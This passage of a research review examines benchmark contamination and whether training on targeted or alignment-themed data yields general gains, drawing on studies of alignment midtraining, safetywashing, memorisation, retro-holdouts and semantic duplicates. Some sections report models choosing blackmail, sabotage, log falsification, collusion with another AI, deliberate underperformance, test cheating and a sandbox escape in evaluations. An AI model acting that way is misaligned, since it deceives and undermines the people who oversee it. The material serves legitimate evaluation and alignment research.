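If the usual comparison of targeted and untargeted tests applied here, nearly the whole gain would count as general. No document was about the textbook dilemmas in the held-out set, so the model can't have learned those answers question by question. But the held-out set rules out much less than a different benchmark would, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets, both offer two options, and both deal with deception, power-seeking and human oversight. The worked example with a hundred data mixes showed that a gain specific to one benchmark persists on new questions from the same makers.

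The more hopeful interpretation is that the documents changed the model's disposition. If so, the model now predicts that an AI will be honest and accept oversight, and it would act that way even when the prompt doesn't spell out the choice.

The model may instead have learned how to respond to this kind of question. The aligned options resemble one another: the AI reports the loophole, flags the pattern for human review, or declines the extra resources. A model that had learned "in a dilemma about AI safety, the AI defers and discloses" could choose the aligned option in almost all of the questions, but that rule might never affect how the same model fixes code or manages someone's email.

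Some of Tice and colleagues' checks support the first reading. They fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which can also make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The resulting models chose the misaligned option much more often, so the questions can detect misalignment that a model picked up elsewhere, but this doesn't show that a lower score always means less misalignment. In another check, GPT-5.2 made misaligned choices less than 1% of the time as a helpful assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI. This confirms that the labels are sensible, but it also means that a model able to recognise the aligned option can produce either score on request.

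The comparison with less closely matched documents favours the second reading. Tice and colleagues replaced the good examples with fiction, either public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion or stories about a virtuous invented entity. Models trained on either kind did much worse on the misalignment questions than models trained on the targeted documents, and the team concedes that similarity to the evaluation "may be the primary driver" of the difference. They offer two other explanations: many of a story's tokens go to plot and scenery, and a small model may be unable to generalise from everyday kindness to high-stakes decisions.

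Two further results are harder to interpret. On a personality test, also multiple-choice, the good examples lowered scores for Machiavellianism and psychopathy but barely changed broader traits such as extraversion, and post-training removed most of the effect. The good examples also did not protect against emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning on harmful advice, all the models gave alarming free-text answers, and no version was consistently better. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on synthetic documents similarly failed to protect against the misalignment that can follow when a model learns to cheat on its tasks. However, both experiments measure resistance to later bad training, and a model with a real but fragile disposition would fail them too.

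To separate the two readings, researchers would have to test the models in situations that another team designed, where any misbehaviour would be unprompted rather than chosen from two options. They would also have to train a model on the bad examples. If good and bad examples improved behaviour equally, the cause would be the documents' subject, not their message. Tice and colleagues' models were too weak for tests that involve long tasks and tools, but they could have answered the same dilemmas in their own words.

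### The same documents in a stronger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, comes close to this test. The researchers made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' good documents (340 million tokens), another was trained on the same number of bad ones, and the third got neither. All three then went through the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have masked the effect.

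The three models ranked as expected on Tice and colleagues' own questions, with the model trained on good documents doing best and the one trained on bad documents doing worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in conversation. OpenAI ran seven tests, including tests of compliance with its rules for model behaviour, deception in real ChatGPT conversations, and a blackmail scenario. The models trained on the good and bad documents performed similarly on five of them. The model trained on the good documents did better in the blackmail scenario, and the one trained on the bad documents did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both matched or beat the model trained without these documents on every test.

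In the last group of tests, the models carried out tasks. In some they could secretly break rules or underperform on purpose, and in others they had coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three models' average scores across these tests didn't differ significantly. The model trained on good documents did best on tests of colluding with another AI and of falsifying logs, but worst on one that involved checking long documents.

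This is fairly strong evidence for the second reading. The effect is clearest on the questions the documents were built around and, on average, disappears when the model has to act. Neither reading predicted the chat results, where documents with opposite messages both helped. OpenAI's researchers suspect that the documents make alignment more salient to the model, so that later training improves its behaviour more efficiently. This would also explain why Tice and colleagues' bad examples lowered the score after post-training.

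OpenAI's result doesn't settle what happened in the original models. OpenAI added the documents after pretraining, and 340 million tokens may be too few for a stronger model. It also used a kind of reasoning training that Tice and colleagues didn't. OpenAI also raises the possibility that documents about AI dilemmas may teach a model to recognise a test, in which case even the improvements in conversation might not carry over to ordinary use.

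### Training on the evaluation and away from it

Anthropic had the same problem at a later stage of training, with a production model. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes chose blackmail, sabotage or framing a colleague in fictional scenarios designed to tempt it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on transcripts in which the assistant resisted. This lowered the average rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%. Training on transcripts in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced the rate to 3%, and using about three times as much of this data reduced it to 1%.

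Training on the scenarios did not reduce misalignment on the company's broader automated alignment assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes a warning sign without removing much of the problem. Their example is a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios of this kind. It had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training relied on broader methods.

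The team then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. These looked nothing like the evaluation, but three million tokens of them also lowered the rate to about 1%, and the resulting model did best on the broader assessment. This gain looks general. It seems to depend on whether the data teaches reasons that apply elsewhere, not on whether someone made the data with safety in mind.

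Training on documents can also improve a model's behaviour in situations the documents don't cover. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which describes the values it wants the model to have. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. In a related study, Anthropic found that training on documents explaining a model's specification, followed by alignment fine-tuning, worked better than the fine-tuning alone on agentic tests unlike the training data, at every scale it tried.

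This makes the failure of Tice and colleagues' stories look less conclusive. They scored both kinds of document on questions that one kind had been written to match, whereas Kutasov and colleagues scored their stories on scenarios the stories weren't based on. The two studies also used models of very different sizes, and their stories differed in how much of a character's reasoning they spelled out. Anthropic's results call for some caution too, because the team compared many versions of its data by their scores on the tempting scenarios. Even data that doesn't resemble those scenarios was therefore partly selected for its score on them.

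### Documents against question-and-answer pairs

Most tests of behaviour consist of questions, so training on question-and-answer pairs might raise a score just by matching the format. This is less likely with documents such as reports and articles. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, compared the two as ways to teach compassion for animals. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents, many of them institutional reports, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

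Their test has 26 open-ended questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and urban planning. A judge model grades each answer on up to 13 points, such as whether it considers the animals' interests and suggests less harmful alternatives. The model trained on documents scored 77% and the one trained on pairs 40%. If the scores depended simply on a match in format, the model trained on pairs would have scored higher.

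However, the model trained on 27 times as much relevant text in the document condition (5.12 million tokens against 0.19 million), because the documents were much longer and because in the other condition it learned only from the answers, not the questions. This difference alone might explain why the documents did better. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and say they are comparing whole training methods.

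They also developed the test alongside the training experiments. The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, wrote the documents and graded the answers. When they tried documents written by other models, those from Grok and Claude led to scores 8 or 9 points lower than Gemini's. They attribute this to data quality, but a grader biased towards its own style would produce the same pattern.

The advantage disappeared during ordinary instruction tuning that had nothing to do with animals. After 2,500 examples, the scores were 48% and 42%. After 5,000, they were 52.2% and 51.7%, which is no real difference. The gap closed partly because the model trained on pairs gained 11 points from tuning on this unrelated material, which suggests that part of the score reflects how well a model answers questions in general.

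The effect Tice and colleagues found survived far more post-training than this. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the difference, because in this comparison they added documents to a model that was already an assistant, whereas Tice and colleagues started from a base model. Tice and colleagues also used roughly a thousand times as much data, about 5.5 billion tokens of good examples.

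The best evidence of a general gain in the animal study is that models trained on documents about animals also gave more compassionate answers about people than models trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned people. This difference remained after instruction tuning. Scores for power-seeking and for willingness to accept correction didn't change significantly, so the effect seems to have spread to a related value but not to alignment as a whole.

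### Safety scores that follow capability

In the cases so far, the developers were trying to change a safety score. They can also change one by accident when they choose pretraining data to raise general ability, if the score depends on that ability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured this dependence for the models of that time in *Safetywashing*. They collected scores for a few dozen models on capability benchmarks such as MMLU and GSM8K, found the single dimension along which the models varied most, and used each model's position on it as its capability score. This dimension accounted for 71% of the variance among chat models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark, oriented so that higher meant safer.

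| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG attacks | Resisting automatically generated jailbreaks | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
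| WMDP, biology | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks followed capability closely. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA and ETHICS followed capability about as closely as another capability benchmark would. The paper's title is its term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues tentatively suggest that tests of whether a model knows what is right tend to follow capability, while tests of what it tends to do may not.

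A developer who selected data for MMLU could therefore reasonably expect a better TruthfulQA score with no change in the model's honesty, along with worse scores for sycophancy and hazardous knowledge. This is an inference, though, because Ren and colleagues compared released models ranging from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. Much of the correlation could come from model size, which developers hold fixed when they compare data mixes.

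Scores on the questions in *Alignment Pretraining* may depend on capability in the same way, because a model has to work out which option is the aligned one. Under the helpful-and-harmless instruction, Llama 2 7B made misaligned choices 19% of the time, OLMo 3 7B 13%, and GPT-5.2 less than 1%. Newer models have also had more safety training, so these figures can't separate its effect from that of capability.

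Later studies mostly find a weaker link between safety and capability, particularly in tests of behaviour. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose dangerous tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on Chatbot Arena. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Capability benchmarks with the same label gave similar rankings, but benchmarks labelled as tests of refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others of the same label. If two tests of "refusal" rank models differently, they can't both correlate closely with capability. Improvement on one safety benchmark is also poor evidence of improvement on another with the same label.

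In the most direct follow-up, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and used MMLU and GPQA to represent capability. R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents' actions, correlated with MMLU at 0.71 on one measure of accuracy. That fits Ren and colleagues' distinction, because spotting a problem depends on knowledge. Success at ordinary customer-service tasks also correlated with capability, at 0.60.

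Behaviour tracked capability less closely. In fictional scenarios that offered a chance to blackmail someone or leak documents, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. When Wang and colleagues extended this test to 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. The correlation between capability and resistance to jailbreaks rose from 0.08 to 0.34, but they couldn't rule out chance as the cause of either change. AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well because it lacks ability. Of the 18 models tested, the one with the best score was Llama 3.1 8B, one of the weakest.

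Correlations across only a few models are unreliable. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and one of R-Judge's measures, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. To find out whether a new data mix has shifted a safety score, a developer would do better to run the safety test on models of the same size trained with and without that mix than to rely on published correlations.

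## New and private test questions

When a score looks too good, evaluators usually write new questions that match the old ones, keep some questions private, or use material that appeared after the model's training ended. These methods work well against memorised answers, which remain a large problem. They do much less about data chosen to suit a benchmark, because text that helps a model answer the old questions usually helps it answer the new ones too.

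### Answers learned by heart

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured how memorisation alone affects benchmark scores. They pretrained small models (34 to 344 million parameters) on web text containing between zero and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models did about as badly as with none. At around a hundred copies, scores jumped towards the maximum. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, the whole gain disappeared, and the models solved fewer than one problem in a thousand on both altered versions.

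Models this small can't do competition mathematics, so they could answer only from memory. A larger model might learn something more general from the same exposure.

Large-scale leaks also occur in released models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited most of HumanEval and OpenBookQA, 80% of GSM8K's test questions and 35% of GPQA's main set. GPQA's restrictions on access evidently didn't prevent this. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base recited 74% of HumanEval. The researchers counted an item only if the question, any options and the reference answer all matched word for word, and one recited program even preserved the typing error "examble". None of the four models recited any of HellaSwag, PIQA or MATH-500, though a model may have memorised an answer without reciting it under this prompt.

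Marking every recited item wrong cut ERNIE's GSM8K score from 91.2 to 17.2. New questions give a fairer correction because they measure what the model can do without the leaked answers.

### Twins of old benchmarks

In 2024 the company Scale AI commissioned GSM1k, a new test designed to match GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how human writers produced 1,205 new word problems, matched to the old ones in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. People also solved the new problems at least as quickly as the old ones.

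In the paper's final version, the largest drops from GSM8K to the new problems were 8 points (13 in an earlier version). Phi and Mistral models of almost every size scored lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half the new problems. Models that gave GSM8K's test questions a higher probability tended to lose more, which points to memorisation, but the relationship was loose. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data resembling the benchmark, or picked their final checkpoint by its benchmark score.

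Those two practices should affect scores on a twin differently. A checkpoint picked for a lucky score on the old questions will do worse on new ones, but data that resembles the benchmark should help with both sets, unless someone modelled it on individual GSM8K problems. The lack of a drop among the leading models is therefore good evidence that they hadn't relied on memorised answers, but weak evidence about anything else. Newer models also led older ones by 19 points on GSM8K until every model had the same preparation for the test, and a twin would presumably still have shown that lead.

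Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, set a stricter standard for twins, which they call retro-holdouts. Their new questions had to pass four tests:

- models from before the original benchmark must find both sets equally hard;
- a classifier must fail to tell the sets apart;
- people must fail too;
- the two sets must be similarly varied in meaning, as measured by embeddings.

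"Benchmark Inflation: Revealing LLM Performance Gaps Using Retro-Holdouts" describes a retro-holdout for one category of TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions. A retro-holdout is a set of new questions written to match an existing benchmark so closely that four tests of similarity can't tell the two apart. The 20 models evaluated scored up to 16 points lower on the new questions, and GPT-4 scored 11 points lower. By the same four tests, GSM1k wasn't close enough to GSM8K to count as a retro-holdout.

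Passing the tests doesn't prove that the sets are equally hard. For two of the three old models, the margin of error on the difference in difficulty was seven or eight points, so the new questions could be several points harder without being detected. Old models are also weak, so testing them wouldn't reveal a difference in difficulty that affects only strong models. Some of the 16 points may therefore come from harder questions, though probably not all.

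A current counterpart is MaxxBench (Lo and Lo, 2026), which takes 89 software engineering tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changes their requirements or starting code, for instance by demanding lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking* reports its own rerun, in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The altered tasks may be harder than the originals, and measuring by how much would require a model that had never been trained on DeepSWE.

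### Private tasks and dated problems

Writing a new test set that closely matches an old one is laborious, especially years later, so some makers now hold back part of a benchmark from the start. Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 tasks for *MCP-Atlas* that require a model to find and combine online tools, then split them at random into equal public and private halves. A random split removes the need to match the halves by hand, since any difference in difficulty between them is due to chance.

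Across the 20 models, the gap between the public and private halves ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. Chance can account for much of that range. With 500 tasks in each half, chance alone gives a model's gap a standard deviation of about three points, and if the errors were independent, the largest and smallest of 20 gaps would typically differ by about ten points. But all the models were tested on the same tasks, so the errors aren't fully independent, and some of the range may reflect real differences between the models.

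Small public samples are even harder to interpret. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, has 30 public and 112 private questions, and the 28 models tested scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the public ones. Publishing questions shouldn't lower scores, so the 30 public questions are probably a little harder.

Some private sets differ from the public one by design. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls that benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro, which has a private subset built from commercial code. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* page reports that Claude Opus 4.1 resolved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones, while GPT-5 fell from 23.1% to 14.9%. The commercial code may be harder for any model, but that alone doesn't easily explain why two models that scored about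 the same on the public tasks ended up about three points apart on the commercial ones. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than either drop. Because the private projects differ in kind from the public ones, the subset may also expose gains specific to the kind of project in the public set, but these figures can't separate that effect from difficulty.

Test problems with known release dates don't have to be kept private. LiveCodeBench, which began in 2024, collects programming contest problems along with their release dates, so an evaluator can test a model using only problems published after its training data ends. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, notes that some models scored sharply lower on problems released after their cutoff. It also warns that results on the later subsets can be noisy because the subsets are small. A sharp drop at the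 cutoff is hard to explain except by exposure to the earlier problems, since cutoffs differ between models and contest problems don't become harder at each one.

### What the comparison leaves out

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a formula that covers all these comparisons:

inflation gap = score on the public questions − score on matched questions the model can't have seen.

Subtracting the second score from the first shows the full effect of memorised answers, because they raise only the first score. Specific gain cancels out because it raises both, as in the earlier worked example.

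The school science question about the glass bottle that cracks in the freezer could be matched with a new question about a garden pipe that splits in January. A model that memorised the first answer may well fail the second question, but a model trained on many school worksheets will get both right. Its inflation gap will be zero, even if the worksheets replaced text on most other facts about water.

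The more closely new questions match the old ones, the more confidently an evaluator can attribute a drop in scores to exposure, but the less the comparison can reveal about targeted data. A random split gives the closest possible match, so it is the worst possible test for specific gain. For example, Apple's targeted models did just as well on test questions that hadn't guided the choice of data as on those that had.

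When a benchmark has one public and one private set, developers can also learn the style of the private questions from the public ones. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) raises this objection, arguing that practice on the public tasks can still tune a model to that kind of task.

The statistical evidence on whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful is thin. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and classed 29 as highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too close to tell apart. Private benchmarks were no less saturated than public ones. But only four of the 60 were private, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. A benchmark can also saturate because models have mastered the task.

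### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a gain can persist on new questions. They looked for semantic duplicates of test questions in Olmo 3's training data, then trained models on such duplicates. They searched a random 1% of the pretraining data and all the post-training data. For each test question, they used embeddings to find the closest training items and had a language model judge whether solving each item would be enough to solve the test question. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs.

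Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a differently written function that does the same thing.

The MBPP figure is reliable, since about 40% of the closest matches to a typical exercise were duplicates. The CodeForces figure is less reliable because it counts a problem if just one of a hundred candidates passes. If the judging wrongly passed only 1% of candidates, independently of one another, 63% of problems would appear to have a duplicate by mistake. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on the second model. A safer minimum is the 28% of CodeForces problems whose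 single closest match was a duplicate. The true share could also be higher than 76%, because the judge missed some real duplicates and the team searched only 1% of the pretraining data.

Decontamination removed few of these duplicates. The best single method, which OpenAI used for GPT-4, looks for shared strings of 50 characters. It caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Olmo 3's own procedure caught 5.8% and 0.1%, and all the methods together caught 10.9% and 0.6%.

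To measure the effect on scores, the team fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct on duplicates of half of each benchmark and tested it on both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark to see whether the gain carried over. Two of the benchmarks, MuSR's murder mysteries and ZebraLogic's grids of clues, were puzzles.

| Benchmark (related benchmark) | Fine-tuning data | Duplicated half | Other half | Related benchmark |
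|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| | Similar items, not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Similar items, not duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
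| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| | Similar items, not duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

(MuSR and ZebraLogic have several kinds of semantic duplicate. The table shows the most altered kind for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.)

In the MuSR experiment, the half without duplicates serves as a private test set, since the model had seen neither those mysteries nor any rewording of them. Accuracy on this half rose by 22 points, as much as on the half with duplicates. Each MuSR mystery is generated from a tree of facts about the suspects' means, motive and opportunity, so a model that learns to look for these facts can solve new mysteries as easily as old ones. An evaluator who relied on a private half of MuSR would therefore have found no inflation.

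Semantic duplicates don't raise scores on every benchmark. They had almost no effect on ZebraLogic scores, though that result is less clear because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half the test.

### How shallow are the gains?

Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains mostly don't carry over to related benchmarks, but two of their three comparisons are weak tests of this. Olmo 3 scores close to chance on TrueDetective, so a modest improvement in solving mysteries might not show up there. ARC-Challenge tests school science, which practice with logic grids was unlikely to improve. HumanEval is the best match because, like MBPP, it consists of short programming problems. The HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points, more than the score on the unseen half of MBPP. That increase is about twice its standard error.

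So the evidence that gains extend to new questions from the same benchmark is much stronger than the evidence that they don't extend to other benchmarks. The team acknowledges this weakness and advises others to choose a related benchmark on which the model scores well above chance. Part of the gain may also come from the worked solutions in the fine-tuning data, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote. Solutions from a better teacher model raised the scores further.

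A second experiment used a duplication rate meant to be realistic. The team estimated from the MBPP search that four in every 10,000 training items duplicate a given test question. They took 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and replaced 500 of them with MuSR duplicates, four for each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes over this data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was higher than without duplicates by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B.

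The Olmo result is the least convincing. Halfway through training there was no difference, and the gap opened partly because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The two Qwen models already showed a clear gain at the halfway point.

The rate is probably high for most benchmarks, although the team calls it conservative. If four in 10,000 items duplicated each of MBPP's 257 test exercises, MBPP duplicates would make up about a tenth of the corpus, unless many items duplicated several exercises. MBPP is also an extreme case because it is full of everyday programming tasks. The team found no natural duplicates of MuSR. The 10 to 11 points therefore show how much duplication at MBPP's rate could change scores on a benchmark like MuSR. Nobody has measured how much duplication changed Olmo 3's published scores.

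### Why similar text helped in one study and not in the other

Fine-tuning on items that were merely similar to the test questions didn't clearly raise scores, and it lowered ZebraLogic scores a lot. Spiesberger and colleagues take this to mean that similarity of topic isn't what raises scores. Apple's BETR experiments seem to show the opposite, since pretraining on documents that resembled benchmark questions raised scores considerably.

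Apple's runs used far more data than the fine-tuning runs. At the smaller of its two main scales, Apple trained each model on 140 billion tokens chosen for their similarity to about 14,000 questions, or roughly ten million tokens per question. The fine-tuning runs took two or three hours on eight processors. A model may learn a little that is useful for a test from a similar page, and a lot from a duplicate. That difference would be too small to distinguish from noise with a small dataset, but not with a very large one.

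The training stages also differ. Apple's models were trained from scratch, so the choice of text determined most of what they learned. Spiesberger and colleagues started with a finished assistant and used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights. An assistant already trained on trillions of tokens has little to learn from a few more pages on a familiar topic.

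The two studies also used different baselines. Apple's researchers compared similar text with the same quantity of unfiltered text, while the baseline in the fine-tuning study was no further training. Such training can lower scores, as ordinary fine-tuning data did for Olmo 3 on MuSR in the second experiment, so similar items might have looked better compared with random items than with no further training.

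Finally, most of Apple's benchmarks test knowledge or common sense, which a model can pick up from any page that contains the right facts, while MuSR and ZebraLogic test a procedure, which a page on the same subject as the question doesn't teach. The "similar" items also weren't always very similar. Nothing in the MuSR search had a similarity above about 0.4, and the nearest matches to ZebraLogic were mostly much easier puzzles, which might explain why those matches did harm.

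The two findings are therefore compatible, and neither study shows how much of the gain from benchmark-targeted selection comes from duplicates. Repeating Apple's selection after removing semantic duplicates from the pool would test this directly. This should be feasible at least for code, because Spiesberger and colleagues have trained classifiers that detect such duplicates with 95% to 97% accuracy for the two programming benchmarks.

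### The routes a private set leaves open

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) groups the ways answers can reach a model by which remedy fails to stop them. The examples below are invented.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | What prevents or exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question, reworded or not | A quiz site copies the bottle question | Keeping the question private |
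| Derivative | The source behind the question | The crawl includes the textbook page that the question's writer used | Tracing sources; questions that combine several |
| Temporal | The outcome | A question asks for a forecast of a harvest that the model has read about | Questions about events after the training cutoff |
| Distributional | The pattern | Thousands of worksheets pose questions of the same form | Altered or regenerated questions |
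| Acquired | The answer, during the test | An agent finds the answer key online | Isolating the model and reading its transcripts |

A private test set prevents only direct contamination, and dated questions help protect against temporal contamination. Acquired contamination has become more serious as models work with tools. Isolating a model may not be enough to prevent it either, since models taking a test of hacking ability escaped their sandbox in July 2026.

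Keeping test questions private prevents some semantic duplicates but not others. If someone rewords a public test question and the crawler collects it, that is a direct leak, which secrecy would have prevented. But programmers also flatten nested lists for reasons unrelated to any benchmark, so a private benchmark of short Python exercises would have duplicates in the training data as soon as it was written.

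Data chosen by benchmark scores fits the distributional type best. To check for it, Angulo and colleagues ask evaluators to choose in advance changes that don't affect the skill being tested, such as new names, different numbers or an irrelevant extra clause, and to report scores on both versions. This can reveal more than a private test set because it can expose a model that has learned a word problem's template without the reasoning. Few evaluators do anything like this. In the team's audit of 41 model reports and evaluation papers, under a quarter addressed regenerated questions and none addressed all five types, though the two people who coded the documents often disagreed.

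Even this check wouldn't detect a bias towards the subjects that the data favoured, because questions with new names and numbers still cover the same subjects.

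## Benchmarks kept out of development, and other tests of transfer

New questions for the same benchmark can favour the same data as the old ones did. To find out whether a gain carries over, an evaluator needs a different benchmark that played no part in choosing the data. A set of such benchmarks is called a sealed suite if nobody consults it until the training decisions are final.

### What OLMo 2's developers held back

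The Allen Institute for AI used six benchmarks to guide the development of OLMo 2: MMLU, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, Natural Questions (factual recall) and DROP (reading comprehension with some arithmetic). It kept four others out of development: AGIEval (admission exams), GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, gains on the development benchmarks largely carried over to the held-out ones.

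After midtraining, the 7-billion-parameter model scored an average of 7.2 points higher on the development benchmarks and 14.1 points higher on the held-out ones. The held-out average overstates how broadly the gains transferred, because GSM8K alone rose by 43.4 points and the other three held-out benchmarks rose by an average of 4.3.

The team stopped keeping GSM8K out of development when they noticed how weak the model was at mathematics after pretraining. They turned 200 of its 1,319 test questions into a development set and used it to compare sources of mathematical text. They also wrote training data specifically to raise the GSM8K score, including 7,924 problems made by changing the numbers in GSM8K's training questions. For the final score they used only the 1,119 test questions they hadn't touched. This keeps lucky results on the 200 development questions from inflating the final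 score, but a gain specific to GSM8K would still show up on the other 1,119. The model did improve somewhat beyond GSM8K, since *Olmo 3* reports that its score on the much harder MATH rose from 5.6 to 19.1 over midtraining.

The team discloses all this in a footnote and a chapter on its mathematical data. Few developers publish enough for an outsider to notice something like this.

### The targeting gap

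The targeting gap, which is the gain on targeted benchmarks minus the gain on untargeted ones, is a simple measure of how well a gain transfers. In Apple's BETR experiments on the DCLM-RefinedWeb pool, the model aimed at the ten Core benchmarks beat DCLM-Baseline by 1.7 points on Core and trailed it by 2.1 on the 39 others, a gap of 1.7 − (−2.1) = 3.8 points. In the Nemotron-CC pool, the gap was 3.5. If the untargeted average varies between runs as much as the Core average does, a gap has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, and both gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

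The result depends on the baseline, though. When the baseline is a model trained on unfiltered text, the same BETR models have a gap of 3.2 points in DCLM-RefinedWeb and −0.9 points in Nemotron-CC. In Nemotron-CC, even the model aimed at Core gained more on the untargeted benchmarks than on the targeted ones. Evaluators should therefore name the baseline, and preferably use two.

A point on one suite may also represent more improvement than a point on another. Suppose that doubling the training compute adds two points to the targeted average but only one to the untargeted average. A gain of 1.7 points on the targeted benchmarks is then equivalent to 0.85 of a doubling, while a loss of 2.1 points on the others is equivalent to losing 2.1 doublings, so the tradeoff is much worse than the 3.8-point gap suggests. Converting each change into a compute multiplier before comparing them would avoid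 this. A similar problem arises when the untargeted tests are so hard that the model is guessing, because it can't show a gain there and a general improvement will look specific to the targeted benchmarks.

An average over a few benchmarks can also depend heavily on one of them. Without GSM8K, OLMo 2's midtraining has a targeting gap of 2.9 points. Nearly all of that comes from DROP, where the score rose by 20 points. Leaving out DROP as well reduces the gap to 0.3 points.

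### Comparing one ability at a time

Calculating a gap for each ability is more informative. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI expanded the development suite to 43 tasks and held out four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics (56 categories of exercises), LBPP (programming) and BBH (reasoning puzzles). The institute says each held-out benchmark matches one broad ability that it targeted. The table compares Olmo 3's gains over OLMo 2, in points, on three of these benchmarks with its gains on the closest group of development tasks for each.

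| Ability (held-out benchmark) | Development, 7B | Held-out, 7B | Development, 32B | Held-out, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (DeepMind Mathematics) | 13.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
| Programming (LBPP) | 20.3 | 14.0 | 19.2 | 13.6 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 2.4 | 4.2 | 0.3 | 2.8 |

Most of the improvement carried over, which is encouraging because some of the data was aimed closely at the development tasks. For example, the team generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training questions in MATH. The gap in programming is about six points at both sizes, but LBPP is hard for these models, so the points may not be comparable.

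BBH rose by 13 to 14 points and has no close counterpart among the development tasks, but it may have been kept out of development less strictly than the other held-out benchmarks. The team instruction-tuned models trained on some candidate midtraining mixes and scored them on its post-training suite, whose published version includes BBH.

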